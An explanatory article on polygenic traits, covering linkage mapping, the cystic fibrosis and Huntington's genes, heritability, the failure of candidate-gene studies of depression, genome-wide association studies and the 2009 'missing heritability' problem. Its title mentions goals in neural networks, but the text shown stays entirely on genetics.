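# Polygenic traits, pleiotropy and missing heritability: how far traits can be located in genomes, and what this suggests about goals in neural networks

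## What it means to locate a trait in a genome

Geneticists call a trait polygenic when many differences in DNA influence it, most of them only slightly. Height is the standard example, and the risk of schizophrenia is another. Cystic fibrosis is not polygenic, because damage to a single gene causes it. For most of the twentieth century, nobody knew how many genes influenced common human traits. Human geneticists expected a handful of genes with moderate effects, according to *An expanded view of complex traits* (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017). For many traits, the searches that began in earnest in 2007 instead found thousands of relevant places in the genome. Many of these places influence several traits at once, which is called pleiotropy. Whether such a trait still has a location depends on what counts as a location.

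### Genes, variants and their neighbours

The human genome is a sequence of about three billion base pairs, the chemical letters of DNA, divided among chromosomes. Each person has two copies of nearly all of it, one from each parent. A gene is a stretch of the sequence that cells use as a template to make a product, usually a protein. Most of the sequence is the same in everybody. A variant is a position where people differ. The most common kind is a single-nucleotide polymorphism (SNP), a difference in a single letter. The alternative forms at a position are called alleles. An allele's frequency is its share of all copies of that position in a population.

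If people mate at random with respect to a variant, the frequency p of one allele determines the proportion of people with two copies of it (p²), one copy (2p(1 − p)) or none ((1 − p)²). For example, cystic fibrosis affects about one in 2,000 children of European descent, and a child must inherit a damaged copy of the gene from both parents to have it. The square of the frequency of damaged copies is therefore 1/2,000, so the frequency is about 2.2%. About one person in 23 then has a single damaged copy and does not have the disease.

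Alleles at neighbouring positions are correlated. A new mutation arises on one particular chromosome, and later generations inherit it along with the alleles around it. Recombination, the exchange of segments between a parent's two copies of a chromosome when eggs and sperm form, gradually separates them. Over short distances this takes very many generations, and the correlation that persists in the population in the meantime is called linkage disequilibrium. Boyle and colleagues put its typical reach at 10,000 to 100,000 base pairs. *Patterns of polymorphism and linkage disequilibrium for cystic fibrosis* (1987) examined four variants near the presumed location of the cystic fibrosis gene, which had not yet been found, in 89 European families. Three of the four correlated strongly with the disease mutation, which they could do without playing any part in the disease. Linkage disequilibrium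 lets researchers test fewer variants, since one can stand in for its neighbours, but it also means that a variant correlated with a trait may only be near the one that affects it.

### One gene, found by its position

Cystic fibrosis clogs the airways with mucus, leading to chronic infection and eventually respiratory failure. By 1983 physiologists knew that chloride passes poorly through patients' sweat ducts and airways. They did not know which protein was defective, so geneticists could not work back from the protein to the gene and instead searched for the gene by its position in the genome.

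The method works because the closer together two places are on a chromosome, the less often recombination separates them when a parent passes them to a child. Geneticists therefore follow markers, which are variants that a laboratory test can tell apart, through families with several affected children. If affected brothers and sisters keep sharing the same parental copies of a marker, the unknown gene lies near it. *Cystic fibrosis locus defined by a genetically linked polymorphic DNA marker* (1985) used this method on 39 families and reported a marker about 15 centimorgans from the disease gene, a distance at which recombination separates the two in roughly 15 of every 100 transmissions. That confined the gene to about 1% of the genome, or 30 million base pairs.

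Finding the gene itself took four more years. In September 1989 *Science* published three papers under the main title *Identification of the cystic fibrosis gene* (1989). For the first, the researchers cloned more than 500,000 base pairs of chromosome 7 by "walking", which uses the end of each cloned fragment to find the next overlapping one, and "jumping", which covers longer distances at a time. One of several candidate sequences in the region was the gene, which is about 250,000 base pairs long. The second paper reported that the tissues affected by the disease make RNA from this gene, and predicted from its sequence that the protein sits in a cell membrane. In the third, Kerem, Rommens and colleagues (1989) showed that about 70% of the mutations in patients are the same deletion of three base pairs, which removes one amino acid from the protein, the phenylalanine at position 508. Their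 data suggested that the remaining 30% were many different mutations of the same gene.

*Welsh, González, and Negulescu share Lasker Award recognizing transformative treatments* (Singer and Budinger, 2025) describes how researchers learned over the following years what the protein does and why the deletion harms it. Michael Welsh's laboratory restored chloride transport in patients' airway cells by adding an intact gene, but adding a gene with the common deletion did not restore it. Soon afterwards the laboratory showed that the protein is itself a chloride channel. The version with the deletion misfolds, and the cell destroys it before it reaches the surface. Cooling the cells lets some of it reach the surface, which suggested that a drug might do the same. The most effective treatment now combines two drugs that help the protein fold with a third that keeps the channel open for longer.

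Antonarakis (2021), in *History of the methodology of disease gene identification*, counts 4,692 genes in which variants cause Mendelian disorders, which are inherited in the simple ratios Gregor Mendel found in peas. Huntington's disease, a fatal degeneration of the brain, was among the first disorders whose gene geneticists sought by its position in the genome. *A polymorphic DNA marker genetically linked to Huntington's disease* (1983) placed the gene on chromosome 4, and a consortium isolated it in 1993. The mutation is an overlong run of repeats of the DNA letters CAG. Rosser and Jones (2021), in *Huntington's Disease Gene Hunters*, report that 40 or more repeats always lead to the disease, 36 to 39 sometimes do, and longer runs tend to bring it on earlier.

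Even so, people with the same number of repeats fall ill at different ages, as the geneticist Naomi Wray points out in Quanta Magazine's *Theory Suggests That All Genes Affect Every Complex Trait* (2018). This is partly because the run of repeats keeps lengthening in the brain during life, at a rate affected by DNA repair genes. So one gene determines who gets Huntington's disease, but several affect when it begins. Whether a condition has a single location in the genome can therefore depend on small differences in how the condition is described.

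### Fisher's infinitesimal model

Height varies continuously, but in 1918 the statistician R. A. Fisher showed that discrete hereditary factors like Mendel's could produce such a trait. The biometricians, who studied continuous traits, had held in the early 1900s that this was impossible. Suppose a variant has two equally common alleles, and each copy of one of them adds a little to height. This variant sorts people into three groups, in the proportions 1:2:1. Two such variants make five groups (1:4:6:4:1) and ten make 21, with most people near the middle. Differences in nutrition and chance blur the remaining steps between groups. As the factors grow in number and shrink in effect, the distribution approaches a smooth bell curve. The limit of this process is called the infinitesimal model, in which very many discrete factors, each with a negligible effect, produce a continuous trait.

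Using the infinitesimal model does not require believing in infinitely many genes. *The infinitesimal model with dominance* (2022) derives the model from ordinary Mendelian inheritance at a finite number M of places in the genome. When M is very large, the approximation should hold for on the order of √M generations (about 100 if M is 10,000), provided that the population is not too inbred and no trait values are very extreme. Plant and animal breeders used the model successfully for decades without knowing how many genes affected any of their traits.

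### How much one variant explains

Fisher's paper also introduced the word "variance", as Charlesworth and Edwards note in *A century of variance* (2018), for the average squared deviation of a measurement from its mean. Squaring is useful because the variances due to independent causes add up to the total variance, so one can ask what share each cause contributes.

Take an allele that has frequency p and adds a millimetres to height with each copy. The number of copies in a person behaves like the number of heads in two tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p, and the variance of that number is 2p(1 − p). Each copy is worth a millimetres, and variance goes with the square, so:

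variance due to the variant = 2p(1 − p)a²

If an allele has frequency p = 0.3, 49% of people have no copy of it, 42% have one and 9% have two. If each copy adds an average of a = 1 mm to height, the variance due to the variant is 2p(1 − p)a² = 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 1² = 0.42 mm². If the standard deviation of height is 65 mm, the total variance is 65², or 4,225 mm², and the variant explains 0.42/4,225, or about 0.01%. Explaining 70% of the variance would take about 7,000 independent variants like it.

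An effect of 1 mm is realistic. In the height data that Boyle and colleagues analysed, the median effect was 1.43 mm among SNPs that reached statistical significance and 0.14 mm among all SNPs. Because the formula squares the effect, a variant with a tenth of the effect explains a hundredth as much variance.

An allele's contribution to the variance in height also depends on its frequency. An allele that adds 10 mm per copy but has a frequency of one in a thousand contributes 0.2 mm², less than half as much as the common allele that adds 1 mm. The rare allele has a much larger effect on the height of someone who carries it, but it accounts for less of the variation in height across the population.

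The formula assumes that effects are additive, meaning that each copy adds the same amount whatever else is in the genome. Real effects may not be additive. In practice, geneticists plot the trait against the number of copies, fit a straight line and take its slope as the additive effect. A genome-wide association study, or GWAS, does this for each of millions of variants. *Gene action, genetic variation, and GWAS* (Hivert, Wray and Visscher, 2021) explains that this slope is a + (1 − 2p)d, where p is the allele's frequency, 2a is the difference between people with two copies and people with none, and d is the amount by which people with one copy depart from the midpoint. When effects are not additive, the slope therefore includes some of the departure from additivity and changes with the allele's frequency, even if the biochemistry stays the same.

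In Hivert and colleagues' sweet pea example, a flower is purple only if the plant has at least one dominant allele at each of two places in its genome, and otherwise it is white, so neither gene affects the colour without the other. Yet when all the alleles have a frequency of one half, additive effects account for 57% of the genetic variance. Hivert and colleagues add that searches across many human traits have found very little non-additive variance. The sweet pea example shows that additive effects can describe the differences in a population well even when the underlying genes interact a great deal.

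### What heritability measures

The heritability of a trait is the additive variance of all variants together divided by the trait's total variance, or h² = V_A/V_P. According to *Genes, culture, and scientific racism*, the term comes from farming in the 1930s, when breeders wanted to know how far milk yield or seed production would respond to selection. A broader version also counts the variance from interactions between alleles and between genes.

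Heritability is the genetic variance of a trait divided by its total variance, so it describes a population, not a single person. If the heritability of height is 70%, it does not follow that 70% of a woman's height comes from her genes. Heritability also changes with the environment. Suppose that 70 parts of the variance are genetic and 30 environmental. If better nutrition for the poor halves the environmental part, heritability rises to 70/85, or 82%, without a change in anybody's DNA. *Understanding the effects of education through the lens of biology* describes research on the IQ of young children that found this pattern, with higher heritability where environments varied less. A trait can also depend entirely on genes and have a low heritability. Genes build two legs in nearly everyone, and most people with fewer have lost a leg to accident or illness, so little of the variation in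 the number of legs is genetic.

A high heritability also doesn't show how many genes are involved, because it is a sum over variants, and many different sets of effects give the same sum. The 7,000 variants with an effect of 1 mm per copy explain 70% of the variance in height, but so would a single variant of the same frequency with an effect of 84 mm per copy. Height would be equally heritable in both cases, though only in the second would there be a gene "for" height in something like the ordinary sense. Fisher's method of estimation cannot distinguish the two cases, because it works from the resemblance of relatives. Twin studies, for instance, commonly take twice the difference between the correlation of identical twins and that of fraternal twins, a calculation that uses no DNA data. One can therefore know that a trait is heritable long before finding any variant that influences it.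 When association studies did find variants, these accounted for less variance than studies of relatives had led people to expect, a gap that *Missing compared to what* and much other work discuss as "missing heritability".

### Three senses of locating a trait

Locating a trait in a genome can mean finding variants associated with it, finding the genes on which those variants act, or explaining how those genes produce the trait. For cystic fibrosis, researchers had an associated marker in 1985, the gene in 1989, and the essentials of the explanation within a few more years. Because each step helped make the next possible, it is easy to treat the three as one.

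Even for single-gene conditions, predicting a trait from DNA is different from explaining it. A laboratory can count the CAG repeats in a person's DNA and say with near certainty whether Huntington's disease will follow. How the repeats cause the disease is less well understood. Cells throughout the body make the protein, but the worst damage occurs in particular regions of the brain. Writing 28 years after the gene was discovered, Rosser and Jones say the leading explanation is that the lengthened protein is toxic, though the loss of its normal function almost certainly plays some role too. They were still looking forward to a treatment that would alter the course of the disease.

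For a polygenic trait each step is harder. An association identifies a locus, a stretch of the genome that often contains several genes. Variants in the stretch tend to be inherited together (linkage disequilibrium), so any of them could be responsible for the association. Boyle and colleagues note that most of the variants behind complex traits lie outside the protein-coding sequence and presumably alter how much of some protein a cell makes, so researchers can seldom identify the gene from a missing amino acid. Once they find the gene, they still have to explain how it affects the trait. Explaining height the way cystic fibrosis has been explained would mean tracing thousands of separate paths, each from a variant to a millimetre of height, unless the paths converge on a limited set of "core genes", as Boyle and colleagues propose. Predicting height requires much less knowledge. Somebody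 who knows a person's alleles and their estimated effects can add up the effects and forecast height, with some error, without knowing what any of the variants does.

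## The search for a few genes of large effect, before 2007

By the early 1990s geneticists had found the cystic fibrosis gene by its position and were close to isolating the one for Huntington's disease. They had also begun to use similar methods to look for the genes behind diabetes, schizophrenia and other common conditions. *Genetic Dissection of Complex Traits* (1994), a review of the methods, described this as harder because most diseases do not follow Mendel's simple ratios. Geneticists still had reasons to expect only a handful of genes per disease. Common diseases run in families, and a few of them have forms that a single gene can cause. *The Future of Genetic Studies of Complex Human Diseases* (Risch and Merikangas, 1996) listed Alzheimer's disease and some forms of breast cancer among the field's successes, along with Huntington's disease. Thousands of genes with tiny effects could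 have produced the same resemblance between relatives, but no method of the time could have found them.

### Linkage mapping

Linkage mapping, the method that located the cystic fibrosis gene, follows markers through families. Its older form uses large families. Suppose an affected parent has ten children, and those who inherit one allele of a marker all fall ill while the others all stay healthy. This pattern would have a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, if the marker lay far from the disease gene, and would be certain if the marker lay right beside it. The base-10 logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities is called the lod score. Here it is about 3, which was the customary threshold for reporting a link. According to Khoury and Yang, linkage mapping in large families was the traditional tool for complex conditions such as bipolar disorder as well as for Huntington's disease.

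With common diseases, however, some people who have a harmful allele stay healthy and others fall ill without it, so a single family is hard to interpret. Many researchers therefore recruited families with two affected children and typed several hundred markers spread across the chromosomes. At each marker, they worked out whether the two children had inherited the same copy from their mother, and likewise from their father. A parent passes on one of two copies at random, so siblings match half the time at a place unrelated to the disease. They match more often near a gene that contributes to the disease, because two ill siblings are both more likely than average to have the harmful allele. The researchers added up the matches across all the families and looked for places where sharing clearly exceeded 50%.

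Risch and Merikangas calculated how large the excess would be. Let the harmful allele have frequency p, and let each copy multiply a person's risk by γ. If the marker is right beside the gene, the expected proportion of matches is:

Y = (1 + w)/(2 + w), where w = p(1 − p)(γ − 1)²/(pγ + 1 − p)²

For an allele with p = 0.5 and γ = 1.5, w is 0.0625/1.5625, or 0.04, and Y is 1.04/2.04, or 51%. Telling 51% from 50% takes very many families. Risch and Merikangas recommended testing for association with the allele itself instead. This test looks at parents who have one copy of each allele and counts which of the two they passed to an affected child. They are expected to pass on the harmful allele in γ/(1 + γ) of cases, which is 60% for γ = 1.5. The table gives Risch and Merikangas's figures for an allele with a frequency of one half, with enough families to give an 80% chance of detection.

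| Risk multiplied per copy by | Sharing by affected siblings | Families needed for linkage | Transmission of the harmful allele | Families needed for association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57.6% | 297 | 80% | 103 |
| 2 | 52.6% | 2,498 | 66.7% | 340 |
| 1.5 | 51.0% | 17,997 | 60% | 949 |

Association needs fewer families than linkage, even though Risch and Merikangas held it to a far stricter threshold to allow for a million tests. Linkage needs more because it detects an allele only through the resemblance of two siblings, so a small effect enters once for each sibling and is squared in the formula for w. For a weak allele, halving the added risk cuts the excess sharing to about a quarter, and detecting a quarter of the excess takes about 16 times as many families. For an allele with a frequency of 1%, the requirement rises from 296,710 families if the allele doubles the risk to 4,620,807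 if it multiplies it by 1.5, which is more than anyone could recruit. Linkage could find genes like the one for Huntington's disease, but not most of the genes that matter for common diseases if their effects were modest. Risch and Merikangas thought that modest effects probably explained why researchers had reported so many loci for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and diabetes but had replicated so few.

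### Fifteen loci for autism

Three years later, a search for autism genes produced evidence of this kind of weakness. *A genomic screen of autism* (Risch, Spiker and colleagues, 1999) began with 97 independent pairs of affected siblings from 90 families, typed at 362 markers. The follow-up added 157 markers and 50 pairs. Pairs in which only one sibling had autism served as a control, since any excess allele sharing in those pairs could not come from the disease.

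The affected pairs shared 51.6% of their alleles and the control pairs 50.8%. The whole distribution had shifted slightly upwards, and no small set of places could account for the shift. If a few genes had accounted for most of the risk, sharing would have been well above 50% near each of them and close to 50% elsewhere. Risch and colleagues concluded that many loci, perhaps 15 or more, contributed to autism.

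The data gave only weak support for this conclusion. The difference was only 0.8 percentage points, and by Risch and Merikangas's own figures, a study of 97 pairs is unlikely to detect even an allele that quadruples the risk. But the conclusion turned out to be too cautious. Other estimates at the time ranged from two to ten genes, and *Genome-wide and Ordered-Subset linkage analyses provide support for autism loci* (2005) still referred to 10 to 20 loci. Sequencing studies later led to estimates of about 1,000 genes. Boyle and colleagues recall that 15 was a strikingly high number in 1999, but find it quaint in retrospect.

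Risch (2000) wrote in a review, *Searching for genetic determinants in the new millennium*, that the methods that had found the genes for rare Mendelian syndromes were failing for common diseases. Geneticists disagreed about what to try next.

### Candidate genes and the serotonin transporter

Many psychiatric researchers had already chosen to guess the gene instead. In a candidate-gene study, researchers pick a gene whose product seems relevant to a disease, choose a variant in it that is cheap to measure, and test whether one allele is more common in patients than in healthy people. This is an association test, so it has more power than linkage, but only if the guess is right.

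The best-known guess linked depression to the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that returns serotonin to nerve cells after they release it. Many antidepressants block this protein. The DNA that regulates the gene has a "long" and a "short" allele, which differ by 44 base pairs and are easy to tell apart in a laboratory. Early studies reported that the variant was associated with depression, but attempts to repeat them gave inconsistent results.

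Caspi, Sugden and colleagues (2003), in *Influence of Life Stress on Depression*, offered a reason for the inconsistency. They had followed a representative group of people from birth and found that stressful events were associated with more depression and suicidality in people with one or two short alleles than in people with two long ones. On this account, the gene affects how a person responds to stress, so a sample of people who had experienced little stress would show no effect. Heimer's news report on the study, *Cooking with Nature And Nurture*, quotes the researchers' suggestion that candidate genes may fail to replicate when samples differ in their exposure to risk. Some genes probably do work this way, but the idea also made candidate genes harder to refute, because a critic could no longer treat a failed replication as evidence that the gene had no effect.

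The paper became one of the most cited in psychiatric genetics, with more than 8,000 citations by 2018. Other researchers tested other genes, and *The Genetics of Major Depression* (2014) counted almost 200 that had been candidates for depression. Different groups' results seldom agreed. Researchers had pooled the available studies for 26 genes, and seven of these reached the conventional significance level, p < 0.05. The serotonin transporter gene was one of the seven, but in one analysis of 39 studies, with 6,836 patients, its short allele raised the odds of depression by only 9%.

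### The retest of 2019

By the late 2010s researchers had genetic data on hundreds of thousands of people and could test the old candidates properly. *Do depression genes exist* (2019), from the University of Colorado Boulder, reported a retest by Richard Border, Matthew Keller and their colleagues. They searched the literature for genes that at least ten depression studies had examined between 1991 and 2016, and found 18. For 16 of these genes, most of the research had focused on a single variant. The team registered its main analyses in advance so that it could not choose them after seeing the results.

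The data came from the UK Biobank, a health study of British volunteers, and from an international consortium on psychiatric genetics. Together they covered 621,214 people, and individual analyses used between 62,138 and 443,264. The UK Biobank had not measured the serotonin transporter variant, so the team inferred it from neighbouring SNPs, and when they checked this method it was right about 92% of the time or better. They examined eight measures of depression, including diagnosis, severity and number of episodes. They also tested whether five measures of adversity, such as childhood abuse and recent trauma, changed the effect of any variant.

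Border's team found one significant association between a candidate variant and a measure of depression. Each copy of one allele of the gene COMT lowered current severity scores by less than 2%. The team tested 16 variants against eight measures, with a threshold of 0.05/16 for each test, so chance alone would produce an average of 0.4 false positives in the 128 tests, and a single small result is unremarkable. None of the variants interacted significantly with adversity. Childhood trauma itself raised the odds of a depression diagnosis by 66%, but this effect was practically the same whichever serotonin transporter allele people had. When the team combined the common variants in each gene, one gene, DRD2, was associated with depression in the consortium's data but not in the UK Biobank. As a set, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

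Border's team used simulations to test an objection from defenders of candidate genes, who had argued that large studies measure depression and stress too crudely. Even if half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma had been assigned at random, the UK Biobank sample would almost certainly have revealed an effect that a study of 1,000 people would have an even chance of detecting. The strong effect of childhood trauma also counts against the objection, since crude measurement should have hidden that too. The retest makes the effects reported in earlier studies very hard to believe, though it does not rule out much smaller effects, or effects of rare variants in the same genes. In the university's announcement, Keller says that depression is heritable, through very many variants that each have a minuscule effect.

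### How the false findings arose

Most of the explanation was available eight years before the retest. *A Critical Review of the First 10 Years of Candidate Gene-by-Environment Interaction* (2011) examined all 103 psychiatric studies from 2000 to 2009 that tested whether a candidate gene and an environment interact. The median sample was 345 people. In a sample of that size, an effect reaches p < 0.05 only if it appears to explain at least about 1.1% of the variance. An effect that really explained 0.1%, which is fairly large for a common variant, would reach significance less than 10% of the time. When it did, the study would overstate it at least elevenfold.

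Low power also changes what a significant result means. Suppose that researchers test 1,000 hypotheses of which ten are true, and that their studies have a 10% chance of detecting a true effect. They will detect one of the ten. At a threshold of p < 0.05, they will also get significant results for about 50 of the 990 false hypotheses, so about 98% of their discoveries will be false. In general:

share of discoveries that are false = α(1 − π)/[α(1 − π) + Pπ]

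where α is the significance threshold, π the proportion of tested hypotheses that are true, and P the power. With more generous assumptions (π = 5%, P = 55%) the share is still 63%. The low value of π is a judgement about how well anybody understood the biology of psychiatric disorders, and the record of candidate genes supports it.

These calculations assume one test per hypothesis, but researchers usually had many to choose from. They could change the measure of depression, count different events as stress, treat the short allele as dominant or recessive, or look at men and women separately. Twenty independent analyses of noise have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. This freedom affected the findings on the serotonin transporter. Two pooled analyses that stayed close to the design of Caspi and colleagues, drawing on 14 replication attempts, found no support for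 the interaction. Another, which included 56 studies and accepted a wider range of stressors, such as hip fractures, found strong support. If the original claim were true, the replications closest to the original design should have been the most successful.

Journals and researchers then selected what to publish. In the 2011 review, 45 of 47 new interactions were significant (96%), but only 10 of 37 attempts to replicate one were (27%). The successful replications were also smaller, with a median of 154 people compared with 377 for those that failed. If the effects were real, larger samples would have replicated them more often. Caspi has argued that small studies measure stress more carefully, which could explain some of this. It does not explain why 17 of the 27 failed replications were published alongside a new positive finding, compared with two of the ten successes. The failed replications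 published without such a finding had a median of 1,019 people, so a failure was apparently easier to publish if it came with a positive finding or a large sample.

### Common diseases and common variants

Candidate-gene studies failed partly because researchers had to guess where to look. Risch and Merikangas had proposed testing variants in every gene instead, once somebody had catalogued them. They assumed 100,000 genes with five variants in each, though there turned out to be far fewer protein-coding genes. They argued that the obstacle was technology, since a study would often need only a thousand or so families.

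The success of such a search depended on the common disease, common variant hypothesis, which holds that much of the inherited risk of common diseases comes from alleles with frequencies of at least a few per cent. Natural selection tends to keep an allele rare if it greatly reduces the number of children people have, but an allele that raises the risk of a disease only slightly, or only in old age, can become common. Such an allele can still account for many cases. In Risch and Merikangas's model, if nobody had an allele that multiplies risk by 1.5 per copy, there would be 36% fewer cases if its frequency had been one half, but only 1% fewer if its frequency had been 1%.

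The hypothesis was also convenient, because researchers could catalogue common variants once and look for them in everyone. Because of linkage disequilibrium, they would not even need to test them all. If the risk came instead from many rare variants that differed between families, this kind of search would miss most of it. Even if the alleles were common, their effects might be smaller than Risch and Merikangas had assumed. By their formula, finding an allele with a frequency of one half that raises risk by 10% per copy would require nearly 17,000 families rather than 949.

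## Genome-wide association studies and the heritability they did not find, 2007 to 2009

By 2007 geneticists could carry out the search that Risch and Merikangas had proposed eleven years earlier. The international HapMap project had catalogued more than three million SNPs and the correlations between them, and companies sold "SNP chips" that read several hundred thousand SNPs in a sample of DNA. By October 2009 researchers had published nearly 400 genome-wide association studies, which found hundreds of variants associated with dozens of traits. Unlike the candidate-gene findings, these associations were usually replicated by other groups. Yet for most traits, the variants found so far together explained only a few per cent of the differences between people.

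### The steps of a genome-wide association study

A study of a disease starts with DNA from people who have it (cases) and from a comparison group (controls). A laboratory genotypes each person, which means reading whether they have 0, 1 or 2 copies of a given allele at each SNP on the chip. The researchers then discard the SNPs and samples that the chip reads unreliably. If one laboratory handled the cases and another the controls, a SNP that one laboratory often misread could look like a cause of the disease.

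The next step, imputation, fills in variants that the chip does not measure. Researchers compare each stretch of a person's chromosomes with a reference panel, a set of genomes measured at many more variants. If everyone in the panel with a certain run of alleles also has a G at a position in between, a person with the same run almost certainly has a G there too. *IBAS*, which presents a method for finding genes through their interactions, started with 393,272 variants from 2007 chip data and used imputation to expand them to about 73 million. Imputation is least reliable for rare variants, because few people in the panel have them.

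The researchers then fit a separate regression for each variant, adjusting for age, sex and ancestry. The slope is the average effect of one copy of the variant. For a disease, a similar regression gives an odds ratio, the factor by which each copy multiplies the odds of having the disease.

The adjustment for ancestry matters because allele frequencies and environments both differ between places. Suppose that half of a sample comes from a region where an allele has a frequency of 60% and people are 20 mm taller because they eat better, and half from a region where the frequency is 40%. Researchers who ignore this difference in their regression will estimate that each copy adds nearly 4 mm to height, even if the allele does nothing. That is more than double the median effect of the significant SNPs in the height data of Boyle and colleagues. Researchers therefore compute principal components,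 the few axes along which the genomes in a sample differ most, which often correspond to geography. They add each person's position on these axes to the regression to compare people of similar ancestry. Many also limited their samples to one ancestry, nearly always European.

Each regression produces a p-value, and a variant counts as significant only if its p-value is below 5 in 100 million (5 × 10⁻⁸). Because neighbouring variants are correlated, testing all the common ones in people of European descent amounts to roughly a million independent tests. If no variant affected the trait, the conventional threshold of 0.05 would produce about 50,000 false positives. Dividing 0.05 by a million gives the stricter threshold, at which such a study has only about a 5% chance of reporting any variant.

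The formula for the share of false discoveries leads to a similar threshold. Suppose one in 100,000 tested variants affects the disease enough to matter, and a study has a 50% chance of detecting each one. At a threshold of 0.05, 99.99% of its significant results would be false, compared with about 1% at 5 × 10⁻⁸.

Finally, researchers test the significant variants again in an independent sample, which can be smaller because a dozen tests need a much less strict threshold than a million. Replication also guards against laboratory errors and ancestry differences peculiar to the first sample. It gives a less biased estimate of each effect too, because chance has usually inflated the first estimate for variants that barely pass a strict threshold.

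### The Wellcome Trust study of 2007

The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, a group of British researchers, established the method with *Genome-wide association study of 14,000 cases of seven common diseases* (2007). They used a chip with 500,000 SNPs to genotype about 2,000 British patients with each disease. They compared every group with the same 3,000 or so controls, which was far cheaper than recruiting new controls for each disease.

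The consortium found 24 independent associations at a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁷, slightly looser than the one that later became standard. Nine were for Crohn's disease (an inflammation of the bowel), seven for type 1 diabetes, three each for rheumatoid arthritis and type 2 diabetes, and one each for coronary artery disease and bipolar disorder. It found none for hypertension. The shared controls may be part of the reason, because many people in any general sample have high blood pressure, which makes the controls more like the cases.

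According to *Optimizing the Power of Genome-Wide Association Studies*, other researchers soon replicated most of the new associations, some of them in other populations. The large samples and strict threshold had solved the candidate-gene studies' problem of false findings, but the threshold also excluded many true associations.

### A region, but seldom a gene

Because of linkage disequilibrium, significant SNPs usually come in clusters, often spread over tens of thousands of base pairs and several genes. The SNP with the lowest p-value may not be the one that affects the trait, since a neighbour can have a lower p-value by chance. If two variants always occur together in the population studied, researchers cannot separate their effects, however large the sample.

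Finding the right variant would not necessarily identify the gene either. Manolio, Collins and colleagues (2009) reported in *Finding the missing heritability of complex diseases* that more than 80% of associated variants lie outside the protein-coding sequence. The gene such a variant regulates is not always the nearest one. Researchers still often labelled a locus with the name of a nearby gene, which made the findings sound more precise than they were.

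There was some evidence that the loci contained relevant genes. Of 30 genes that common variants had implicated in blood lipid levels, 11 were already known to carry rare mutations that cause severe inherited lipid disorders. Manolio and colleagues also suggested studying more people of recent African ancestry, in whom correlations between variants extend over shorter distances, so an association covers a smaller region. Identifying the relevant gene in a region and working out its effects later became a separate field of research.

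### What the early studies could detect

Whether a study detects a variant depends mainly on the number of people, N, and the share of the trait's variance that the variant explains, q. The test divides the estimated slope by its standard error to get a number called z. For small q, z is on average √(Nq), and chance scatters it around that average with a standard deviation of 1. Significance at 5 × 10⁻⁸ requires a z of at least 5.45. For an 80% chance of reaching it, the average must be 0.84 higher, or 6.29. So:

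N = 6.29²/q = 39.6/q

A study needs about 4,000 people to detect a variant that explains 1% of the variance, and about 40,000 to detect one that explains 0.1%. The variant in the earlier example, which adds 1 mm to height per copy and has a frequency of 30%, explains 0.01%, so detecting it requires about 400,000 people.

In 2008 the largest study of height had a little over 30,000 people. At that size, the average z for the 1 mm variant is √3, or 1.73, and the chance of reaching 5.45 is about 1 in 10,000. If 7,000 such variants accounted for 70% of the variance in height, the study would probably have found none of them. A variant that explained 0.1% would have had an even chance of being detected. The 40 or so loci then known for height together explained about 5% of the variance, an average of 0.125% each, which is close to the smallest effect that studies of this size could reliably find.

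Studies of diseases had the same problem. The Wellcome Trust study had enough power to detect odds ratios of about 1.5 to 1.7. For an allele with a frequency of one half, it was almost certain to detect an odds ratio of 1.5, but had only about a 28% chance of detecting one of 1.2 and less than a 0.5% chance of detecting one of 1.1. Most of the common variants found by 2009 had odds ratios between 1.1 and 1.5. Those near 1.1 were presumably a small sample of many more, but nobody could tell how many from the significant results alone.

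### The shortfall

Manolio and colleagues collected estimates of how much the known loci explained. They used different measures for different traits, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

| Trait | Loci | Share explained | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age-related macular degeneration | 5 | 50% | Extra risk to patients' siblings |
| Crohn's disease | 32 | 20% | Genetic liability to the disease |
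| Lupus | 6 | 15% | Extra risk to patients' siblings |
| Type 2 diabetes | 18 | 6% | Extra risk to patients' siblings |
| Height | 40 | 5% | Total variance |
| Early heart attack | 9 | 2.8% | Total variance |
| Fasting glucose | 4 | 1.5% | Total variance |

Macular degeneration, which damages the retina in old age, came close to what geneticists had hoped for in the 1990s. Five loci, several with large effects, accounted for half of the disease's tendency to run in families. Type 2 diabetes had more than three times as many loci, but they accounted for only 6%. The loci found for height explained 5% of the total variance, which is about 6% of the heritability if the heritability is 80%. Later accounts, including *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance* (Liu, Li and Pritchard, 2019), often give the 5% as a share of heritability, but the difference is trivial compared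 with the heritability left unexplained.

Maher (2008) expressed the problem in centimetres of height in a *Nature* news feature, *Personal genomes: The case of the missing heritability*. About 29 cm separate the tallest 5% of a population from the shortest 5%, and genetic differences would account for up to 27 of them. The known variants accounted for 6. This seems larger than 5% because differences in centimetres scale with the square root of the variance, and the square root of 5% is about 22%. Even so, the geneticist Joel Hirschhorn, who had led one of the height studies, told Maher that the variants predicted height far less well than asking people how tall their parents were.

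The feature compared the missing heritability to stolen goods and described six places where it might be hidden. In February 2009 the US National Human Genome Research Institute held a workshop on the problem, which led to the review by Manolio and colleagues. They compared the missing heritability to dark matter, which astronomers can't see but detect by its influence. This comparison assumes that the heritability exists, though they also considered that some of it might not exist. They also pointed out that few researchers had expected the first studies to find most of the relevant variants. Researchers had hoped to find some, and by that standard the studies had done better than expected.

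Relatives resembled each other much more than the known variants could explain. Natural selection keeps most harmful alleles rare, which could explain why the common ones had small effects. It did not explain this gap, however, because selection would make heritability low, as Manolio and colleagues note. Explaining the gap required finding inherited differences that the studies had missed, or showing that the resemblance had another cause.

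### Many small effects or rarer large ones

The simplest explanation was that many more common variants affected the traits, but their effects were too small to reach significance. If so, researchers would keep finding new loci as samples grew, mostly with smaller effects than those already found. Variants that fell short of the threshold would also predict the trait when used together. Studies of several diseases had already found more loci as their samples grew, and the statistical geneticist Peter Visscher told Maher that a combined analysis of height in about 100,000 people was under way. A sample that size would give 80% power to detect a variant that explains 0.04% of the variance.

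The geneticist Leonid Kruglyak did not welcome this explanation. He calculated that it would take thousands of variants to approach a heritability of 80% or 90%, and that in the extreme case almost every gene might have a variant that affects height. "You don't like to think about models like that," he said. If a disease has thousands of causes, each with a negligible effect, it is not obvious where to start looking for a treatment. Liu and colleagues nevertheless attribute most of the missing heritability to such variants.

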